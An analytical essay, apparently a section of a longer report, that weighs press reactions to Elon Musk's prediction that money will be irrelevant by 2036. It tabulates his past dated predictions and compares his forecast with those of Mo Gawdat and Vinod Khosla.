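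## Replies in the press and Musk's record with dated predictions

Musk has a poor record with dated predictions. He has met deadlines for things his companies could build once or in small numbers, such as a robot prototype. He has missed most of those that depended on solving a hard technical problem or making millions of machines, and abundance by 2036 would require both. The replies in the press are a weaker test of his forecast, because several mix arguments with attacks on Musk. The most useful replies are about who would own the machines and how people would live until the abundance arrived.

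### Limited resources

Lance Ulanoff, a journalist who has covered technology for decades, replied to Musk on 28 July in TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*. He starts with the homeless people he sees in New York and the seventh of the world's people who he says live in poverty. He argues that AI can't change how people get goods and services because resources and energy are limited, and AI uses a great deal of electricity and water.

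Ulanoff's point about homelessness is good, since New York is already rich and still has people without homes. His point about resources is weaker, because we can't infer from the amount of electricity AI uses today how much it could help produce later.

Musk agrees with him about electricity but told Beddoes that AI's water use is "negligible, almost nothing". He is about right for the United States as a whole. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, less than a thousandth of what the country withdraws from rivers, lakes and wells. A large data centre could still strain the water supply of a dry town.

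### Support from cryptocurrency advocates

Musk also has supporters among cryptocurrency advocates. The journalist Colliander (2026) reports in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, that they have begun to cite Musk's April post on X, in which he proposed the cheques. Colliander adds that economists reject Musk's remedy, and considers the cryptocurrency argument weak too.

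The usual case for bitcoin is that governments create too much money, so dollars lose value, while nobody can create more than 21 million bitcoins. Musk's proposed cheques strengthen that case only if his forecast of deflation is wrong. If prices fall despite the cheques, as he predicts, dollars will gain value and savers will have less need for bitcoin.

### Who would own the output?

In an October 2026 interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, Musk repeated his forecast that energy and mass would replace money, according to Lenta.ru's *Маск предрек неважность денег* (2026). Anastasia Baboshkina, an economist at the Financial University in Moscow, answered questions about the idea on 21 October. In *Экономика будущего по Маску* (2026), she calls it a distant scenario and expects money to survive in digital form. She argues that automating payments doesn't remove the need for money.

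She expects the owners of automated companies to receive the income from automation. She cites research suggesting that AI could change, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of the world's jobs, and calculations by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI will increase both world output and income inequality. The 40% includes jobs that AI could change without eliminating. In 2024 the IMF published a similar figure for jobs exposed to AI, including many that AI might make more productive.

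Baboshkina can imagine energy replacing money only in a world where a minority manage the robots and most people work to supply energy and computing power. People who did more valuable work would get more goods, and those who didn't work would get a minimum. This is almost the reverse of Musk's prediction. Such a system would also still do much of what money does, because people would earn a claim on goods by working.

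Her answer about ownership matters more, because Musk left that question open. But it describes what would happen under present ownership, which governments could change with taxes or public shareholdings.

### Missing details and misplaced quotations

Gizmodo complained that Musk's answers didn't stand up to scrutiny. The German technology site it-daily made a similar but milder complaint in *An Era of Abundance?*, noting that he gave no detailed economic explanation of how the payments would work. The complaint is fair, since Musk didn't specify the size of the cheques or the number of robots.

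Gizmodo mixes this criticism with insults, calling Musk's worldview "often fascist" and comparing him to a wounded child. Even if accurate, neither description is evidence of how many robots the world can build by 2036.

Gizmodo also makes Musk look more evasive than he was. In its account, Beddoes asks how everyone would get a high income, and Musk replies by asking what people want money for. In The Economist's full interview, he asks this nearly half an hour earlier, in reply to a different question. He answers Beddoes's question about high income by pointing to the Treasury cheques.

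Bellofiore and Vertova make fun of Musk throughout their essay, but their objection that wealth gives its owner control over the future is a good one and does not depend on the jokes. By contrast, the "swift online mockery" that Fortune (2026) reported shows mainly that many people found the prediction ridiculous.

### Does the direction matter more than the year?

Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026) is much more favourable. The Italian newspaper produced it with its own AI tool and a long prompt from its editor. The article condemns many of Musk's political views but argues that readers should judge his ideas about technology separately.

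Il Foglio argues that nobody should take 2036 literally, because Musk often gets his timelines wrong and then achieves things that other people had called impossible. It says that if the cost of production collapses, the main economic problem will be how to distribute the output, whenever that happens. But the article criticises Musk for skipping the transition, when jobs would disappear and wealth would collect in the companies that own the models, chips and robots. Baboshkina makes a similar objection, although Il Foglio is far more sympathetic to Musk.

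SpaceX's record supports the claim that Musk delivers late. In 2011 he announced that its Falcon Heavy rocket would fly in 2013. It flew in 2018, and two of its boosters landed so that SpaceX could reuse them. Beddoes conceded something similar about Starship, the company's newest rocket, telling Musk that his record suggested its planned launches would "happen at some point".

Driverless taxis are a less flattering example, because Musk was right that they would come but a competitor launched them first. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, the year for which Musk had promised a million Tesla robotaxis.

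For many purposes, the year matters as much as the direction. Someone deciding whether to save for retirement needs to know whether money will lose its importance in 2036 or 2076. Without a date, the prediction is also almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say the abundance is still coming.

### Musk's financial interest

Musk could profit if investors believe him. Beddoes pointed out that SpaceX, in its share prospectus, seemed to expect most of its future revenue to come from AI. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give him shares worth up to about $1 trillion over ten years if the company meets a series of targets, including delivering a million robots.

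His stake isn't evidence that the forecast is false, since someone who expected a robot boom would naturally invest in robots. A stake in AI also doesn't determine what people predict about money. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI would also gain from an AI boom, disagreed with Musk's October comments, according to BFM.ru's *Илон Маск: в будущем деньги будут неактуальны* (2026).

Musk's financial interest also explains only part of what he said. If he had wanted only to raise his share prices, he would have done better to leave out his prediction that money will end, which gives investors a reason to sell. Fortune reported that SpaceX's shares fell 4.8% on the Monday after the interview, but they had been falling since June, so the interview may have had little to do with the drop.

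The target in Musk's pay award gives a rough idea of what Tesla's board considers ambitious. In September Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported Musk's vision of a billion robots within a decade. That is a thousand times the target, though Tesla may beat it and other companies will build robots too. If the world has 100,000 humanoid robots at the end of 2026, the number would have to grow by about 151% every year to reach a billion ten years later.

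### The "batting average"

During an argument about Europe, Musk told Beddoes that civil war in Britain was inevitable if current trends continued. She replied that evidence would show which of them was closer to right. Musk said that he was very good at predicting the future and that his "batting average", a baseball term for a hitter's success rate, was "very high for a human".

Musk also complained of a "Cassandra effect", after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. The complaint is odd because his forecasts have helped persuade investors to put hundreds of billions of dollars into his companies.

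Musk claimed that a "super majority" of his statements are very accurate and will come true, though perhaps not when he expected, unless there is "some change in direction." Those two exceptions would excuse almost any failure, but predictions with a deadline are easier to check.

The Polish article *Roboty i AI zlikwidują pieniądz do 2036 r.*, published by Geekweek, lists several of Musk's failed predictions. The table uses two of them and adds eight others about self-driving cars, robots and AI. All had deadlines in 2026 or earlier. Because Geekweek was looking for mistakes, the additions were chosen to include successes. The predictions are therefore not a random sample, and the share that came true is only a rough guide to Musk's accuracy.

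| Date made | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fully self-driving Teslas in about three years | 2018 | Missed. They were still not on sale to consumers in August 2026, according to Geekweek |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed. An owner's car crossed the country under supervision in December 2025 |
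| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed. Tesla had 42 driverless taxis registered in Texas in May 2026, while Waymo had 577 |
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed, though AI improved faster than most forecasters expected |
| August 2021 | A prototype humanoid robot | 2022 | Met in September 2022 |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human | 2025 | Missed. AI beat people at some tasks but could not do most whole jobs |
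| May 2024 | A supercomputer with 100,000 AI chips | Autumn 2025 | Met about a year early |
| July 2024 | Useful robots working in Tesla's factories, then large-scale production for other companies | 2025 and 2026 | Missed. Musk agreed in July 2026 that humanoid robots were not yet capable enough |
| January 2025 | A paid robotaxi service in Austin with nobody in the cars but passengers | June 2025 | Partly met. The service opened on time with an employee in each car, and rides without one began in January 2026 |
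| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the American population | End of 2025 | Missed. Tesla offered rides only in Austin and the San Francisco area |

Musk claimed to be right about a large majority of his predictions, but he fully met two of the ten deadlines and partly met one other.

The first three failed predictions all depended on Tesla solving self-driving, so they are closer to one large mistake than to three separate ones. Musk had also made some forecasts conditional on regulators' approval, including those about a million robotaxis and half of the population. But regulators weren't the main obstacle to the million robotaxis, since Tesla didn't yet have a car that could drive safely without supervision.

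Musk's AI forecasts deserve some credit even though they missed. In 2020 few people expected machines to write professional software or solve research problems in mathematics within six years. Someone who took Musk's warning seriously would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed it, but would have been badly misled about when ordinary office work would change.

### What the record implies for 2036

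Musk's dated predictions have been most accurate when his own companies could meet the deadline by building one machine or a small fleet. Even the supercomputer, his clearest success, used chips that another company already made in large numbers. His predictions have been least accurate when they depended on a machine handling unpredictable situations, such as busy streets, or on going from a few machines to a great many. The abundance he predicts would need hundreds of millions of robots that could cope with any home or building site.

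Governments, central banks and landowners also influence whether money still matters. Musk directs his own engineers, but he can't make Congress send cheques or other manufacturers charge less for their robots.

Musk's record can also be used to estimate how late his predictions tend to come true. The table compares three that came true or nearly did. In July 2017, Musk promised that by the end of that year Tesla would make about 5,000 a week of the Model 3, the car with which it moved into mass production. The last two columns apply each delay to the ten years between the interview and mid-2036, first by adding the same number of years and then by lengthening the ten years in the same proportion.

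| Prediction | Promised wait | Actual wait | 2036 with the same delay in years | 2036 with a proportional delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Model 3 cars a week | 5 months | 11 months | 2037 | 2048 |
| Falcon Heavy's first flight | 32 months | 82 months | 2040 | 2052 |
| Self-driving trip across the United States | 14 months | 110 months | 2044 | 2105 |

The range is too wide to give a new date. It also leaves out all of Musk's promises that haven't come true, which makes his delays look shorter than they are. The cross-country entry is also generous to Musk, because the driver supervised the car and ended the trip in South Carolina rather than New York.

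Hardly any of Musk's ten-year forecasts are old enough to check. In 2011 he said SpaceX might send a person to Mars in ten years at best, or 15 to 20 at worst. Geekweek gives the range as 10 to 12 years and counts the forecast as a failure. SpaceX has missed the best-case date, but the worst-case deadline is 2031.

Musk's date for AI passing the intelligence of all humans combined was moving later even before 2026. In March 2024 he said this would probably happen by 2029. When he spoke to Beddoes, he still put it about five years away, or around 2031. A change this small could easily be rounding, especially since Musk called the latest date a guess. But if the abundance depends on AI that capable, each year's delay leaves less time to build the robots before 2036.

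A forecast that depends on several events is also less likely to come true than any one of them. Suppose Musk had a 70% chance of being right about each of four things: AI that can do any job, enough capable robots, falling prices and cheques large enough for everyone. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening by 2036 would be

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24,

or about one in four. The true calculation is more favourable to Musk in one respect, because better AI would help to design robots and cheaper robots would help to lower prices. But 70% is far higher than his success rate with the ten deadlines above.

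## Similar forecasts from Mo Gawdat and Vinod Khosla

Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, and Vinod Khosla, a technology investor, agree with Musk that machines will be able to do most human work and make goods very cheap, but neither gives much support to his date. Gawdat expects 12 to 15 years of hardship before the abundance, so the hardship would still be going on in 2036. Khosla's most detailed forecast has output growing about elevenfold in 50 years rather than in ten years.

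### What Gawdat predicted

Gawdat was chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects, and has written books about happiness and AI. In August 2025 he appeared on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, whose show notes, *Ex-Google Exec (Mo Gawdat) on AI* (2025), summarise his forecast as a global collapse and a 15-year dystopia, followed by "heaven". He called the idea that AI would create new jobs "100% crap", according to Fortune (2025), and said AI would be better than people at everything, "including being a CEO".

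His later forecasts were more urgent. According to the notes for his next appearance, The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), he said in June that 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027. In September he predicted that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of that year, Βλαχάκης (2026) reported in *Mo Gawdat*. He expected the biggest change to come from AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own.

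The 30% figure will almost certainly prove wrong. In the United States it would mean losing about 48 million jobs, more than twice as many as were lost in March and April 2020. But total hours worked were still rising slightly in the third quarter of 2026. Even in Citrini Research's gloomy February scenario, American unemployment is only 10.2% in 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

Gawdat is less definite about money. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Mo Gawdat Discusses*, he said that the costs of energy and production would fall towards zero, so that "basically everyone gets everything", but immediately added that capitalism doesn't work that way. At a conference held by the South African financial firm PSG, he questioned whether money would keep its present meaning once everyone had a guaranteed income and AI created most of the value. He gives dates for the job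 losses and the hardship, but not for the end of money.

### From layoffs to collapse

Gawdat blames the hardship on how companies will use AI, not on the technology itself. Moonstone's *Why AI could change everything we value about work and wealth* reports his example from the PSG conference, an AI matchmaking service called Emma.love that he co-founded. He estimated that it would once have taken 350 engineers four years to build, but a tiny team did it in weeks. When one company can cut costs that much, its competitors have to follow or go out of business. The workers they dismiss are also customers, so if every company automates, he said, "nobody has jobs, and nobody can buy anything, and so the economy collapses".

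Suppose 100 companies each pay $10 million a year in wages, and their workers spend all of it, spread evenly over the 100 companies. One company replaces its staff with machines that cost $4 million a year. It saves $6 million and loses only $100,000 in sales, because its former workers did 99% of their shopping elsewhere. If all 100 companies do this, each saves $6 million but loses $10 million in sales. No company has a reason to keep its staff, even though they all end up worse off when every company automates.

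The sales recover if somebody else spends the money. The machine makers now receive $4 million from each company, and the owners could spend what they save on wages. If they all spent this money on goods or new factories, total spending would not fall. Owners tend to save more of their income than workers do, so some fall is likely, but a government could make up for it by sending people money, as Congress did in 2020. The collapse Gawdat describes therefore requires owners to save their gains and governments not to replace the lost spending. He doubts that every government would act. A universal basic income resembles the centralised redistribution that many capitalist societies oppose, he said, and "some nations are going to really struggle with that".

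Gawdat also thinks that AI will remove the basis of capitalism, which he calls labour arbitrage, meaning "to hire you for a dollar and then sell what you make for two", as quoted in Briefly's *Former Google X exec says AI threatens capitalism and CEO jobs*. But a business can make a profit without hiring anyone, as a vending machine owner does by buying snacks for a dollar and selling them for two. Capitalism could survive the end of wages, with profits going to fewer people. That would fit Gawdat's other worry, that a few AI companies will gain enormous power without democratic control.

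### Why the hardship would end

Gawdat told the PSG conference that the next 12 to 15 years could be more disruptive than the Great Depression or the Second World War. Counted from 2026, that period would end between 2038 and 2041. He did not explain how he arrived at its length or severity.

He expects competition to end the hardship as well. Once some organisations let a superior AI make their decisions, the rest will have to do the same, until AI makes most of the world's important decisions. Gawdat calls this "humanity's salvation". He argues that intelligence creates order, and that a very advanced intelligence would avoid conflict and destruction because they waste energy.

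This is the weakest part of his forecast, because avoiding waste is a way of pursuing a goal and doesn't make the goal a good one. An AI could run a weapons factory efficiently. Gawdat partly recognises the problem, because he also says people must teach AI ethics, mainly through their own behaviour, which it learns from. He thinks they can shorten and ease the hardship by starting to deal with job losses and AI governance now. If AI doesn't turn out to be benevolent, only these human efforts could end the hardship.

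### "Only if the politics permits"

Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and now runs the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Within four days of Musk's interview, Khosla wrote on X that he would "modify" the prediction. He wrote that money would be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", Lichtenberg reported.

Khosla's "only if" makes political consent a necessary condition, but not necessarily a sufficient one. He also doesn't specify what politics has to permit. Voters could prevent the abundance by restricting AI, or they could allow it and leave nearly all the gains to the owners, in which case money would still matter a great deal to everyone else.

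In his reply, Khosla linked to his 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, which discusses both dangers. He expects resistance from established organisations, such as the American actors' union, and from politicians who exploit fear of AI. He also warns of a world in which "a small elite thrives while the rest face economic instability", especially if a democracy lacks strong policy.

He argues that AI differs from earlier inventions because it can replace thinking. Engines multiplied muscle power, and computers and phones helped people think, but AI multiplies brainpower. He expects expert advice to become nearly free, robots to make physical labour cheap, and AI to find new deposits of minerals such as lithium and copper. Prices would fall and people could consume more.

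The same process would hurt workers. Employers would need less labour, so wages would fall relative to the income of those who own capital and new ideas. Retraining would not help much if AI could do the new jobs too. Average income could therefore rise while the typical person's income fell. Khosla compares this with the decline of farm work, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 (he says a majority) and 4% by 1970. That decline took three generations, and he expects AI to change work much faster.

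In March 2026 Khosla said that labour makes up $15 trillion of American GDP and that this "will mostly go away". Labour income is nearly half the economy and pays for much of what companies sell, so his figure suggests how large Gawdat's missing demand could be. But Khosla thinks voters can solve the problem because they decide the rules of capitalism. In *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, he argues that this requires a new tax code but no new institutions. Without a new code, he warns, a democracy with widespread underemployment may decide that capitalism itself is the problem.

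Khosla is less consistent about who will hold power. In his essay, he says a few companies are unlikely to dominate AI because the tools are becoming cheap and easy to use. He also says no technology chief executive is likely to own anything near a controlling interest, but Musk has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX.

### Eleven times richer, but by 2074

Khosla's essay includes a growth forecast, which makes it possible to compare his abundance with Musk's. He suggests that AI could raise annual American growth from 2% to between 4 and 6% for 50 years. At 5%, he calculates, GDP per person could reach about $1 million. The arithmetic is right if the population stays the same, since

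1.05^50 ≈ 11.5,

and American GDP per person was about $85,000 in 2024. This is roughly the elevenfold increase in Musk's "thousand percent" example, but Khosla's would arrive around 2074. After ten years of 5% growth, output would be only 63% higher.

His robot forecast is just as far from Musk's. He wrote that there could be a million two-legged robots in ten years and a billion in 25. If the number grew by the same percentage each year between those dates, there would be about 2.5 million in 2036. Even if each did the work of three people, they would replace fewer than 8 million workers worldwide.

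Khosla may expect faster change now than he did in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he thought AI would be able to do 80% of all jobs and that today's five-year-olds would never need to work. The essay had a lower figure, 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, or 64% of all work if jobs are of similar size. That would leave people a fifth of the work in most occupations, which could be a bottleneck. But even the newer forecast doesn't require abundance by 2036, since a child who is five in 2026 turns 18 in 2039.

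The essay also does not describe the end of money. Khosla predicts that someone earning $40,000 will be able to buy far more than someone earning $300,000 can today, so people would still have incomes and pay prices. He also expects Americans to keep spending $300 billion a year on doctors' work but to get ten times as much care for it, with the cost of each consultation falling by 90%.

At a Stanford event, Khosla predicted five years of rapid productivity growth and cost cutting followed by a "deflationary decade", according to Lichtenberg. If the five years began in 2026, prices would fall from about 2031 to 2041, and people would still be using money in 2036.

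### The three forecasts compared

| | Musk | Gawdat | Khosla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of abundance | 2036 | About 2038 to 2041 | Gradual, with output up elevenfold by about 2074 |
| Money | Won't matter in 2036 | May lose its present meaning, no date | Buys much more, and stops mattering by 2036 only if politics permits |
| Work | Optional, because machines do every job better | 30% of jobs gone by 2027 and most of the rest later | AI can do most work, and the need for a job fades over a few decades |
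| Transition | "A bumpy road" of unstated length | 12 to 15 years, possibly worse than the Great Depression | "Very messy", probably from about 2034 to 2049 |
| Who must act | The Treasury, by sending cheques | Governments, companies, investors and individuals | Elected politicians, by redistributing income |
| Financial interest | Shares in Tesla and SpaceX | An AI company and a book about living with AI | A stake in OpenAI and other technology companies |

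Khosla's essay is ambiguous about when the messy period would occur. He divides the future into the next ten years, years 10 to 25 and years 25 to 50, then says the "10-25 year transition" could be very messy. He probably means the middle period, which would put 2036 near its beginning.

The three men agree that AI and robots could eventually do most work, that production could become very cheap, and that people without wages would then need another source of income. Their forecasts differ more than their shared talk of "abundance" suggests. Musk expects within ten years what Khosla's growth forecast reaches in 50. Both predict deflation, but Khosla considers it a danger as well as a benefit, because falling prices don't help people who have lost their income.

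They also disagree about who will be in charge. Musk thinks AI probably will be, and Gawdat hopes it will be. Khosla expects people to keep the power to take decisions away from AI, and his plan relies on voters using their power.

### Do three forecasts count for more than one?

Similar forecasts add evidence only if the forecasters have different reasons for them. Suppose someone gives a prediction a 10% chance, and thinks experts are twice as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Three experts who made it for independent reasons would raise the chance to 47%. If all three relied on the same reason, they would count as one expert, and the chance would rise only to 18%.

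Khosla says he predicted both abundance and growing inequality in a 2014 essay, nine years before Musk spoke of a universal high income to Rishi Sunak, so he did not simply copy Musk. But Musk, Gawdat and Khosla all reason mainly from the rapid improvement of AI, which anybody can observe and which already counts in Musk's favour. Gawdat's experience with Emma.love is additional evidence, but only about software. It doesn't show that robots can build houses or that governments will share the gains.

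Their financial interests also overlap. Khosla Ventures paid $50 million for 5% of OpenAI in 2019, valuing the company at $1 billion, according to Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla's AI Vision* (2025). Investors valued it at $500 billion in 2025. The investment makes Khosla's call for redistribution more credible, since investors like him would presumably pay much of the cost, but it doesn't make his optimism about the technology more credible.

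Podcasts and newspapers also choose which forecasters the public hears. Someone who expects AI to change little by 2036 is less likely to get a two-hour interview than someone who predicts hell followed by heaven. So three dramatic forecasts are easy to find regardless of what most people who work in AI believe.

Gawdat's and Khosla's forecasts are evidence against Musk's 2036 date. Both men share his confidence in AI and stand to gain if others do too, but Gawdat expects people to still be in serious trouble in 2036, and Khosla expects there to be at most a few million robots by then.
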